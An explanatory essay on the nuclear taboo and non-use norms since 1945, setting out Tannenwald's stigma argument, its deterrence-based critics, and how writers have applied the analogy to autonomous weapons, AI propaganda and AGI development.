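# The nuclear taboo and non-use norms as an analogy for restraint in AI

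## Nuclear non-use since 1945 and its appearance in AI debates

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), puts the dead at over 200,000, most of them civilians. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Political scientists call this nuclear non-use and disagree about its causes. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and helped prevent their use. Since the mid-2010s, a few writers on AI have asked whether a similar prohibition could form against some uses of AI, or against building certain AI systems at all.

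### The record

In the early decades, few people expected nuclear weapons to go unused. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. President Eisenhower told reporters in March 1955 that one should use a nuclear weapon "exactly as you would use a bullet". He also authorized military commanders to use nuclear weapons in urgent situations when they could not reach him (Eryn MacDonald, 2022, *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*). During the Korean War, and again in the 1954 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu (islands off the Chinese coast that Taiwan held), some senior American officials talked openly about ending the fighting with nuclear weapons and introduced plans to do so. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to Tannenwald, senior officials had little serious discussion of using them.

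The weapons were available. The Soviet Union and seven other states built them after the United States did, and in the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000. Both superpowers deployed tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields, and made extensive plans to use them if a conventional war went badly.

Nuclear states also fought, and sometimes lost, wars against opponents who had no bomb. China attacked American forces in Korea years before it had nuclear weapons. In Vietnam the United States dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs but did not use a nuclear weapon. Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands in 1982, Iraq attacked American forces and Israel in 1991, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan. Tannenwald notes that military historians find it rare for a weapon that proved useful once to go unused the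 next time.

It is hard to say how much this record proves, because the causes of something that did not happen are hard to isolate. During the Cold War, the major powers also fought no conventional wars against each other, two blocs dominated world politics, and Europe had settled into accepted spheres of influence. Any of these conditions might have contributed to non-use. There were also repeated close calls through human or computer error, and Tannenwald herself grants that luck played a part. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study in which language models played out simulated nuclear crises, also warns of survivorship bias. Historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, because every crisis since 1945 has ended that way. The record would therefore look the same whether the prohibition was strong or the world was lucky.

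### Norm, taboo, tradition, stigma

Much of the dispute turns on words that everyday speech runs together.

A *norm* is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as a state or a laboratory. For example, armies expect one another not to fire on medics, and an army that fires on them has broken a norm even if no court punishes it.

A *taboo* is an especially forceful norm. Tannenwald takes the word from anthropology, where it covers things that people do not do, say or touch because they regard them as dangerous. She uses *nuclear taboo* for the prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons, which does not cover retaliation. The taboo is the belief that first use would be wrong, not the record of non-use, which the belief is meant to help explain. Such a taboo makes it hard for a president to say something like Eisenhower's remark about bullets. In 2007 Tannenwald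 wrote that major leaders no longer talked about using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but that claim now looks dated. MacDonald lists Donald Trump's nuclear threat against North Korea in 2017 and Vladimir Putin's threats over Ukraine in 2022, and she argues that such threats wear the taboo down without breaking it.

The *tradition of non-use* is a weaker idea. The record of non-use restrains leaders through reputation and precedent, even if they feel no moral horror. For example, a president might see nothing uniquely evil in a small nuclear strike on a remote airfield, but respect the tradition to avoid ending decades of non-use or giving rivals an excuse to follow. Tannenwald often uses "tradition" and "norm" interchangeably, while other scholars keep them apart because a leader who only calculates about precedent may calculate differently next time.

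*Stigma* is social disgrace attached to a weapon or practice, so that using it damages the user's standing. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) give the example of the treaty against cluster munitions, which has 111 signatories and, in their view, has harmed users' reputations in a way that did not happen before. A state that used nuclear weapons might face condemnation by other leaders or censure at the United Nations. Nobody knows how severe the stigma would be because no state has yet faced it.

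The nuclear taboo is a norm against using a weapon, which differs from a *non-possession norm*, a norm against building or owning one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 concerns possession. Under it, five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire any. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would get the bomb as simply the latest military technology, then gave up the idea, and South Africa dismantled the devices it had. The taboo alone would not explain those choices, but a non-possession norm would. American and Soviet arsenals grew through most of the Cold War even as, on Tannenwald's account, using them became less and less acceptable. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has outlawed both use and possession for its members since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state had signed it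 when MacDonald wrote in March 2022.

### How the comparison reached AI

In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the first large campaign against AI weapons. It sought a *pre-emptive ban*, meaning a prohibition that states adopt before a weapon is in wide use, on fully *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without further human decision. Human Rights Watch (2015), which coordinated the campaign, named as its models the civil society campaigns behind the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, rather than nuclear non-use.

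Nuclear weapons entered the discussion with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced on 28 July 2015. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) repeats a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, but uses the bomb mainly as a contrast. It argues that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would soon reach the black market. Its precedent for restraint is the conduct of scientists. Most physicists supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers, and the letter suggests that AI researchers could take a similar stand. It does not appeal to the record of nuclear non-use. An early count by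 the Future of Life Institute (2015) gave 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

Asaro supplied the missing reference a week later, in the week of the seventieth anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he discussed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons alongside the bombings. Frank Sauer, who had published a book on deterrence, taboo and American nuclear non-use in 2015, argued for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016).

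The idea of stigma spread to AI more broadly at about the same time. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017, first published online in 2016), Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, proposed stigmas against AI that does not benefit society. He compared the AI field with others where people had tried to change behaviour, mainly environmental protection. He was concerned with both systems already in use and *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

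By 2018 some writers were explicitly comparing autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons. In April, *Beyond the Ban* (Loke, 2018), an undergraduate dissertation at Cambridge, proposed an "autonomous weapons taboo" modelled on the nuclear one, to support a treaty and responsibility practices for states, firms and researchers. The dissertation rates both kinds of weapon high in military value, but it rates autonomous weapons high on dual use (the same technology serves civilian and military ends) and nuclear weapons low. It also notes that other states would find it harder to establish that someone had deployed autonomous weapons. In July the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called on people to stigmatise the abuse of AI. Common Dreams (2018) reports that he likened autonomous weapons to bioweapons, so campaigners were drawing on more than one precedent. In August,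 *What the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can learn* (Levornik, 2018) looked for lessons in the antinuclear movement, whose British wing had produced the peace symbol for a march in 1958.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended the comparison from protest to arms control. In *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018), he compared the spread of military AI with that of nuclear weapons and concluded that arms races are not inevitable and that small communities of experts can help to curb them. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he developed the same parallel and added a warning about accidents in complex systems. Maas wrote in 2018 that states may slow or avert proliferation, and in 2019 he added that they could do this by building norms into institutions. Because proliferation concerns who owns a weapon, the norm he had in mind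 was closer to non-possession than to the taboo on use.

The last of the early works appeared in 2022 and 2023. In an October 2022 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared AI with weapons that states had tried to limit before, including nuclear weapons. They expected arms control for AI to be difficult but possible under the right conditions (CNAS 2022). The same year, Maas compared the choice not to build *advanced AI*, the general and highly capable kind that writers on catastrophic risk have in mind, with states' decisions not to pursue other technologies, including nuclear weapons. In January 2023, in a report on automated propaganda, Josh Goldstein and co-authors considered whether a norm could develop against using language models for that purpose, as one had against using nuclear weapons.

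After that the nuclear comparison became much more common, and its focus shifted largely from stigma to inspections and treaties. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United States Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, was a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of experts signed a statement that ranked controlling AI alongside preventing nuclear war. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) found opinion split between people who saw nuclear arms control as a useful guide to competition in AI and people who saw it as a distraction from what is new about the technology. The idea of stigma did not disappear entirely, and the Uppsala researchers of 2026 want willing states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major military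 powers, hoping that its standards will spread.

### A small strand of a larger literature

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) helps gauge how prominent the nuclear taboo is in AI debates. Sophia Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

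She sorts them by the problem they address. One group studies the early years of nuclear technology, including the failed Baruch Plan for international control, to see how societies first handle a transformative invention. Another covers strategy and security, for instance by adapting the logic of mutual assured destruction to rival AI projects. A third deals with international institutions and agreements, where an "IAEA for AI" is both the most popular proposal and the most criticised. The last draws on nuclear safety rules and liability law for domestic regulation.

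The nuclear taboo is not one of the four areas, and norms come up only in passing, as an aid where inspectors cannot verify compliance or as part of a proposed treaty. Of the early works above, from Baum to Goldstein, Hatz cites only Maas's 2019 article and Scharre and Lamberth's report. Her method partly explains the gap. Her example search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" but neither "taboo" nor "stigma", and her rule about existing law would remove some of the writing on autonomous weapons. Even so, the 43 works cover inspections at length and include very little on why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

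The taboo argument also requires a closer similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than most of this literature does. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful without close similarity because it gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic competition, shows them what has failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. But the argument that stigma could restrain AI because it restrained the use of nuclear weapons is a causal claim. It fails if stigma did not restrain their use, or if the conditions that made the stigma possible are absent for AI.

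Writers who disagree over those two conditions take three positions. Some hold that people built the nuclear stigma through protest, diplomacy and the choices of officials, and could build one against certain uses of AI. Others hold that non-use had different causes, chiefly fear of retaliation and the weapon's limited military value, so it offers little hope for restraint in a technology that armies and companies find useful every day. A third group holds that stigma is powerful but needs a disaster first, and AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. However, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* against the familiar but too simple story that the shock of 1945 persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

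## The case that moral stigma restrained the bomb and could restrain AI

The view that people built the nuclear stigma, and could build another one, rests largely on two articles that Tannenwald published before her 2007 book. In 1999 she tried to show that a moral norm had changed American decisions about nuclear weapons, which gives writers on AI evidence that a stigma can restrain a powerful state. In 2005 she traced where the norm came from, and they can use that history as an example of how to build another.

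### Why fear of retaliation leaves a gap

Tannenwald accepts that deterrence explains a good deal. From the late 1950s the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation gave each superpower a reason not to strike the other. But she thinks deterrence does not explain four other patterns.

The most important is non-use against opponents who could not strike back. For about ten years after 1945 the United States had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead, and it did not use the bomb again. China, Argentina and Iraq all attacked nuclear-armed states, which is also odd if the weapons frighten everybody, and she suggests that the attackers may have expected the norm to protect them. Drawing on the political scientist Harald Müller, she adds that small states without the bomb do not behave as if they lived in constant nuclear danger. Many states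 that could have built nuclear weapons also chose not to, including Sweden and Switzerland, which had no American security guarantee.

Some of these patterns are better evidence than others. Argentina could have judged in 1982 that a quarrel over remote islands was too small to provoke a nuclear reply, regardless of any moral stigma, and a state can decline to build a bomb because it costs too much. Non-use against defenceless opponents is harder to explain without stigma, although an ally of the opponent might still have retaliated.

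Another rival account relies on neither the taboo nor retaliation. Leaders might have held back because they had few bombs, their forces were not ready, or they feared the long-term consequences. To distinguish this account from her own, Tannenwald asked what evidence a historian would find in the records if each were true. If only material interests mattered, officials would have discussed escalation, supplies, targets and disadvantages to the United States. If a taboo mattered, some of them would have mentioned it, in what she calls "taboo talk". An official might treat the taboo as one consequence to weigh, warning that allies would be outraged. Another might say that the United States simply does not do such things. She regards this refusal to calculate as a sign of a stronger norm.

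She also argues that the burden of justification shifted. In 1945 the few officials who doubted the bomb had to justify their doubts. By her account, later officials who wanted to consider nuclear use had to justify even raising it. She traces this shift through four American decisions between 1945 and 1991, all made when the United States did not face nuclear retaliation.

Politicians gain from sounding moral, so their statements about the taboo could be posturing. Tannenwald answers that some of the people who described the taboo as a constraint disliked it and wanted to be rid of it, so they had little reason to invent it. This is a good answer, but it does not show how much the taboo weighed against everything else.

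Tannenwald's most ambitious point is that material and moral factors are hard to separate. A realist (a scholar who explains what states do by their power and interests) would say that the United States did not need nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991 because its conventional forces were good enough. Tannenwald replies that the country had those forces partly because the stigma had led its leaders to look for alternatives. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can trace almost any practical reason for non-use back to the stigma.

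She calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation for non-use, without claiming that it is the only cause or explains most of it. She thinks that without the taboo, somebody would probably have used a nuclear weapon during the Cold War. She also concedes that the United States may be an easy case, because public opinion reaches leaders more readily in an open democracy.

### Three effects of one norm

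Tannenwald distinguishes three kinds of effects that norms can have. *Regulative* effects limit something that people would do anyway. A speed limit regulates driving, and the taboo regulates war by forbidding first use. These effects are easiest to see in people who disagree with the norm. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the taboo was a mistake but still had to plan around it. In October 1953 he told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo".

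*Constitutive* effects create categories and identities. Castling, for example, exists only because the rules of chess define it. Similarly, the taboo helped to define a class of unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction" and a class of "conventional" weapons that armies may use without special excuse. It also became part of what governments mean by a civilised state. In 1991 President François Mitterrand of France rejected nuclear use against Iraq as a resort to "barbarian methods".

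The dispute over the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978 shows how much it mattered that a weapon was nuclear. This small nuclear weapon released more radiation than others but less blast and heat. The political theorist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the requirements of just war theory that soldiers spare civilians and avoid excessive destruction. Opponents feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and after broad public protest President Jimmy Carter shelved it, while the United States kept its far more destructive warheads.

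*Permissive* effects are side effects that arise when a norm focuses moral attention on one class of weapons and other weapons attract less. During the Gulf War, American-led forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. Their bombing also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo helped shield such practices from criticism.

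Anyone who wants a stigma on AI has reason to worry about permissive effects, in which condemning one use makes others seem acceptable. If governments came to regard only fully autonomous weapons as shameful, they might tolerate a weapon whose operator approves, without checking, every target the software suggests, even if it killed the same people.

### Who built the taboo

Tannenwald (2005) notes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that nuclear weapons carried no special stigma in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans in surveys soon after the war approved of the bombings, and most officials saw them as a continuation of years of air raids on cities. She attributes the stigma that developed later mainly to a grassroots movement, Cold War power politics and states without nuclear weapons. She adds two less organised causes, the choices of individual leaders and the record of non-use itself, which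 became a convention and then something like an obligation.

Individual leaders influenced the taboo early on. President Harry Truman, who had ordered the bombings, refused to give the military custody of nuclear weapons. In 1946 he put them under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could authorize their use. The bomb had its own rules before the public objected much to it. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

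#### Cold War power politics

Diplomats supplied the category of "weapons of mass destruction". In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, drafted a phrase for a joint American, British and Canadian statement about atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". He later wrote that he had mainly meant biological weapons. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the wording in its first resolution, in January 1946. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. This definition grouped the bomb with poison gas and disease rather than with the incendiary bombs that had killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945.

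The Soviet Union had its own reasons to insist on the difference. It had large conventional forces, while the United States and its allies relied heavily on nuclear weapons, so a prohibition on use would have weakened the West more. Soviet diplomats regularly proposed one during the 1940s and 1950s, while their government was building bombs. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council began the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which Tannenwald says 500 million people signed. American officials dismissed the proposals as propaganda. But both governments wanted to look peaceful to the rest of the world, so they felt obliged to attend disarmament talks, which kept attention on the special status of nuclear weapons.

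#### The grassroots movement

The antinuclear movement spread after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, and its main concern was fallout. By July 1953 scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Many people had thought of the atomic bomb as a very large explosive, but campaigners and scientists taught them to see it as closer to a poison. The physician Albert Schweitzer made this case in radio appeals from 1957, and other protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament put most of its effort into the moral argument. By the mid-1950s American polls showed a majority against using nuclear weapons first, well before most policymakers took that view.

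The Eisenhower administration noticed the stigma and tried to get rid of it. In an October 1953 policy paper, it told planners to treat nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. From 1953 until about 1958, Dulles attacked what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In a 1957 article he argued that newer nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction, which in effect excluded the smaller ones from the category of weapons of mass destruction. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about radiation.

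The campaign failed. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for the general use of nuclear weapons in local conflicts. In August 1958 Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in forcing certain policies on the United States. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. According to Tannenwald, no earlier agreement had banned the testing of a weapon.

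This episode is probably the best evidence in the 2005 article, because a government with strong reasons to make the bomb an ordinary weapon tried for years, and its leaders explained in private why they had failed. It is weaker evidence about what they would have done with the bomb if the public had not cared.

#### States without nuclear weapons

States without nuclear weapons had the most to gain from a taboo because they had no other protection against nuclear attack. From 1961, newly independent and non-aligned countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. They kept up the pressure in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, and American records show that officials repeatedly felt they had to "show progress".

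This pressure turned the moral category into legal restrictions. Mexico proposed a Latin American zone free of nuclear weapons, and when the United States joined it in 1967, it accepted its first legal limit on its right to use them. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise was only political, but an official who wanted to use a nuclear weapon had to explain in more places why the case was an exception.

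#### Keeping the line in place

The line between nuclear and other weapons also needed defending against exceptions that looked harmless. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use "peaceful nuclear explosions" in industry, while the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to cover every nuclear explosion. The United States dropped the programme in 1974, partly because of doubts about feasibility and the environment. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument against the programme was that it would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

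Schelling's own theory offers a simpler explanation of why the line held. A *focal point* is a solution that parties can settle on without talking because it stands out. "No nuclear weapons" stands out in a way that "only small nuclear weapons" does not, so rivals who want to limit a war can both settle on it. Tannenwald accepts that this may help explain why a total prohibition beat a partial one, but she denies that the line was already there, because officials and campaigners had to draw it and then maintain it as engineers built smaller nuclear weapons that looked more like conventional ones.

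Some of the taboo's later strength came from fear. After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they wrote shared rules into arms control agreements. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each agreed to remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. Tannenwald's case against a purely strategic explanation therefore depends on timing. She says the strategic stalemate became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed, and that the United States opposed the norm the whole time it was forming. She also argues that Soviet propaganda worked because Western protesters and developing countries were making the same demand for their own reasons.

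She calls the taboo widespread but probably not universal, and she worries about the threats that India and Pakistan have exchanged since 1998. Terrorists might want to break it for the shock. She thinks it could survive a single breach if other states condemned the user and refused to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But she considers it more fragile than the taboo on incest, which has lasted through countless violations, because a nuclear explosion is very public and the society of states is small and has few ways of containing the damage.

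### The argument applied to AI

Maas expects norms to slow the spread of a weapon through *norm institutionalisation*, which means building a shared belief into treaties, agencies and official procedures. Before the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency existed, for example, an official who disliked nuclear weapons had only his opinion. The agency had staff and a budget to argue for restraint, and it did so against the Atomic Energy Commission. If AI followed the same path, general unease about some military uses would lead to a set of rules, and then to a group of officials with a professional interest in defending them.

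His other mechanism is the *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share knowledge and a view of what policy should follow from it. Governments facing a new technology do not know what to fear or what to ask for, and these experts can advise them. They also meet colleagues from rival states, so the same ideas can reach both sides, as at the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together from 1957 to discuss nuclear dangers. Maas looked to such groups mainly to curb vertical proliferation, the growth of arsenals in states that already have nuclear weapons.

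Maas's warning about accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used the term *normal accidents* for failures that come from a system's overall design. They happen where many parts interact in unexpected ways and one failure sets off the next faster than an operator can intervene. Maas expects many military AI systems to be prone to such accidents. He therefore regards assurances of "meaningful human control", the usual diplomatic promise that people will make the important decisions, as largely inadequate. This matters for the stigma argument because a taboo influences people who are deciding whether to act, and does little to prevent an attack that nobody decided on.

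He also notes key differences between the two technologies. Hatz cites him for the view that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon. She also reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, relevant to his first mechanism, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that view, institutions formalize an existing common interest more than they create one.

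Tannenwald's taboo restrains heads of government, whereas Baum's stigma would work on the people who design AI. In his 2017 article, Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, which constrain or pay researchers to build beneficial AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Laws and funding conditions are extrinsic, while colleagues' expectations are intrinsic, as is a stigma that researchers have come to share. Baum thought earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important, partly because attitudes inside the field can decide whether an outside rule succeeds. A researcher who thinks a safety rule is pointless will look for ways around it, while another may not need the rule because her colleagues would be ashamed of her for doing what it forbids.

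The nuclear case offers some support for this, since Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran the defence and state departments in the 1960s, privately opposed first use even though official policy threatened it. It also suggests a risk that AI researchers who feel accused will campaign against the stigma, as Dulles did for years after he saw it coming.

The July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons also appealed to researchers' conscience and professional self-interest. It compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and who broadly supported the treaties against them. It added that AI researchers would not want others to tarnish their field, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. Two months earlier, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley,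 who signed the letter, had argued in *Take a stand on AI weapons* (2015) that doing nothing amounted to a vote for the weapons. He wanted professional societies to debate the question and vote on it, just as physicists, chemists and biologists had taken positions on the weapons their sciences had made possible.

The chemists and biologists show that a profession can support a ban, but it is less clear that a profession can stop a weapon. The atomic scientists are a discouraging example. In the Franck report of June 1945, a group of them proposed alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan and hoped that public opinion would come to reject it as it had rejected poison gas. The government dropped the bomb two months later. They failed to change that decision, though their hope about public opinion looks better in hindsight. Uppsala University researchers reported in September 2026 that the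 states developing autonomous weapons most actively were still blocking agreement in the UN talks.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein and co-authors, extends the argument from weapons to propaganda. The paper raises the concern that language models would make it cheaper to run influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to change what an audience thinks. It cites Tannenwald's 1999 article as evidence that norms have powerfully restrained states, alongside the norms against assassination and the widespread use of mercenaries. It then describes three stages by which political scientists think a norm takes hold. In the emergence stage, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others to change what they regard as acceptable. In the cascade, many countries quickly adopt the norm. In the last stage, people take it for granted.

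The nuclear story fits these stages fairly well. Campaigners did much of the early work in the 1950s, the General Assembly majority and the treaties followed in the 1960s, and by the end of that decade many officials no longer thought nuclear use worth discussing. Goldstein and co-authors wanted norm entrepreneurs to begin the same process for AI propaganda. They looked beyond governments, suggesting that developers could hinder such uses of their models and that the marketing and public relations industries could refuse to sell AI-run influence operations to politicians. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which nobody can hide, an influence operation is meant to go unrecognised by its audience.

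### Later versions

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a broader argument in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*. He expected many people to come to see developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, as immoral and to treat the industry accordingly. Ambitious graduates would go elsewhere, investors would worry about their reputations, and researchers would have to defend their work to friends and family. This pressure could work without legislation. It resembles the grassroots pressure in Tannenwald's history, but the antinuclear movement made it shameful to use the bomb, whereas Miller wants it to become shameful to build AGI at all.

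McNamara's 2024 paper restates the comparison more cautiously, through treaties. He notes that the nuclear analogy came back into fashion for AI just as several nuclear arms control treaties were collapsing. He thinks its admirers and critics tend to choose their examples too narrowly, and that a wider look at the geopolitics of arms control turns up both useful and irrelevant parallels. He also observes that leaders of great powers often describe AI as an arms race in which whoever falls behind will lose status. This makes a stigma harder to establish, because a leader who sees AI this way will probably regard restraint as a way of losing.

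In 2026, Uppsala University researchers proposed a treaty among willing states to work around such leaders. Its founders would set a goal and a deadline, bring in civil society, and decide by vote so that no single government could block the result. The non-aligned states used a similar advantage after 1961 in the General Assembly, where they could outvote the nuclear powers.

### The argument in six premises

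These writers differ in what they want to stigmatise, but their arguments have a common structure:

1. After 1945 a moral stigma helped to keep states from using nuclear weapons, in addition to fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapons' military value.
2. People created that stigma through protest, diplomacy and official decisions. The bomb's destructive power did not produce it automatically.
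3. People could create a similar stigma around some kinds of AI without first suffering a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima.
4. Those kinds of AI are distinct enough for people to agree on what the stigma covers and to notice when somebody breaks it.
5. The stigma would restrain governments, companies and researchers who could gain from breaking it, including some who do not share it.
6. Where the danger lies in building a system at all, a stigma could stop people from building it as well as from using it.

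If all six premises are true, a deliberate effort to stigmatise certain kinds of AI has a reasonable chance of restraining them. Premises 1 and 2 are Tannenwald's, and she defends them mainly with American evidence. The other four come from writers on AI, and her two articles don't establish them.

Not every author needs all six premises. Goldstein and co-authors write about how people use existing language models, so they don't need premise 6. Miller does, and so does Baum when he writes about superintelligence. But Baum could still make his case without premise 1, because his examples of changed behaviour come mainly from environmental protection. Maas thinks serious danger would remain even if all six were true, because accidents can happen among people who fully share the norm.

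## The case that deterrence and limited usefulness explain non-use

Many scholars doubt that a moral stigma did much to keep nuclear weapons unused. They argue instead that leaders feared retaliation, found the weapons a poor fit for the wars they were fighting, or worried about their reputation and the precedent that using them would set. Which explanation is right matters for AI because anyone who wants to copy nuclear restraint needs to know what produced it.

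### Fear of retaliation

A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed state risks nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of research on non-use, quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who thought "a little reasoning" was enough to show that provoking such retaliation would be "obvious folly". On this view, leaders do not need moral horror or complicated calculation to hold back.

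Fear of nuclear retaliation can also protect a state without the bomb if it has a nuclear ally. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so when the United States fought China in Korea, it was fighting the ally of a nuclear state. This partly answers Tannenwald's objection to the deterrence account. She counts about ten years when the United States had little to fear from nuclear retaliation, but its monopoly lasted only four, and it fought no major war during them. Deterrence explains Britain's non-use in the Falklands War less well, because Argentina had no nuclear ally to retaliate on its behalf.

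Goddard and Larkin think scholars often conflate two reasons why retaliation deters: the damage it would do and its credibility, meaning how likely the attacker thinks it is. A simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose a leader expects a gain *G* from a nuclear strike and sees a probability *p* of retaliation that would do damage *C*. The strike is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*. If the damage would be a hundred times the gain, a retaliation risk of just over 1 per cent is enough to deter. The political scientist Robert Powell made a similar point, that a threat needs less credibility as the damage from war increases.

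Waltz emphasized the damage a state could suffer in a nuclear war. Other strategists, including Schelling and Herman Kahn, thought a state also had to work to make its threats believable. Critics of Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened an overwhelming nuclear response to aggression, said it left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide, and that an opponent might doubt it would choose suicide.

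Small, accurate nuclear weapons make it important to know whether the severity of retaliation or the credibility of the threat did most to prevent nuclear use. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, and half of the warheads fired at a target should land within roughly 120 to 200 metres of it. The newer B61-12 bomb has a lowest setting of 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. If severity did most, such weapons make nuclear use more likely, because an attacker could expect a milder reply. In the calculation above, if *C* fell to five times *G*, only a retaliation risk above 20 per cent would deter. If credibility did most, they make nuclear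 use less likely, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe.

Some of the best evidence that fear of retaliation explains restraint comes from non-nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and concludes that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, while international condemnation does not. Nazi Germany killed people with poison gas on a vast scale but never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws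 of war, the other almost always did the same.

Restraint of this kind can also end by accident. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

### Poor military fit

Leaders may also have left nuclear weapons unused because the weapons seldom suited their aims. A large nuclear weapon destroys a city, but governments since 1945 have mostly fought for territory, an ally's survival or a change of regime. Fallout can drift over the attacker's own troops, its allies or land it wants to hold. Guerrillas in a jungle offer few targets large enough to justify a nuclear weapon, and aircraft with ordinary bombs can destroy most bridges and airfields. On this view, no taboo is needed to explain non-use.

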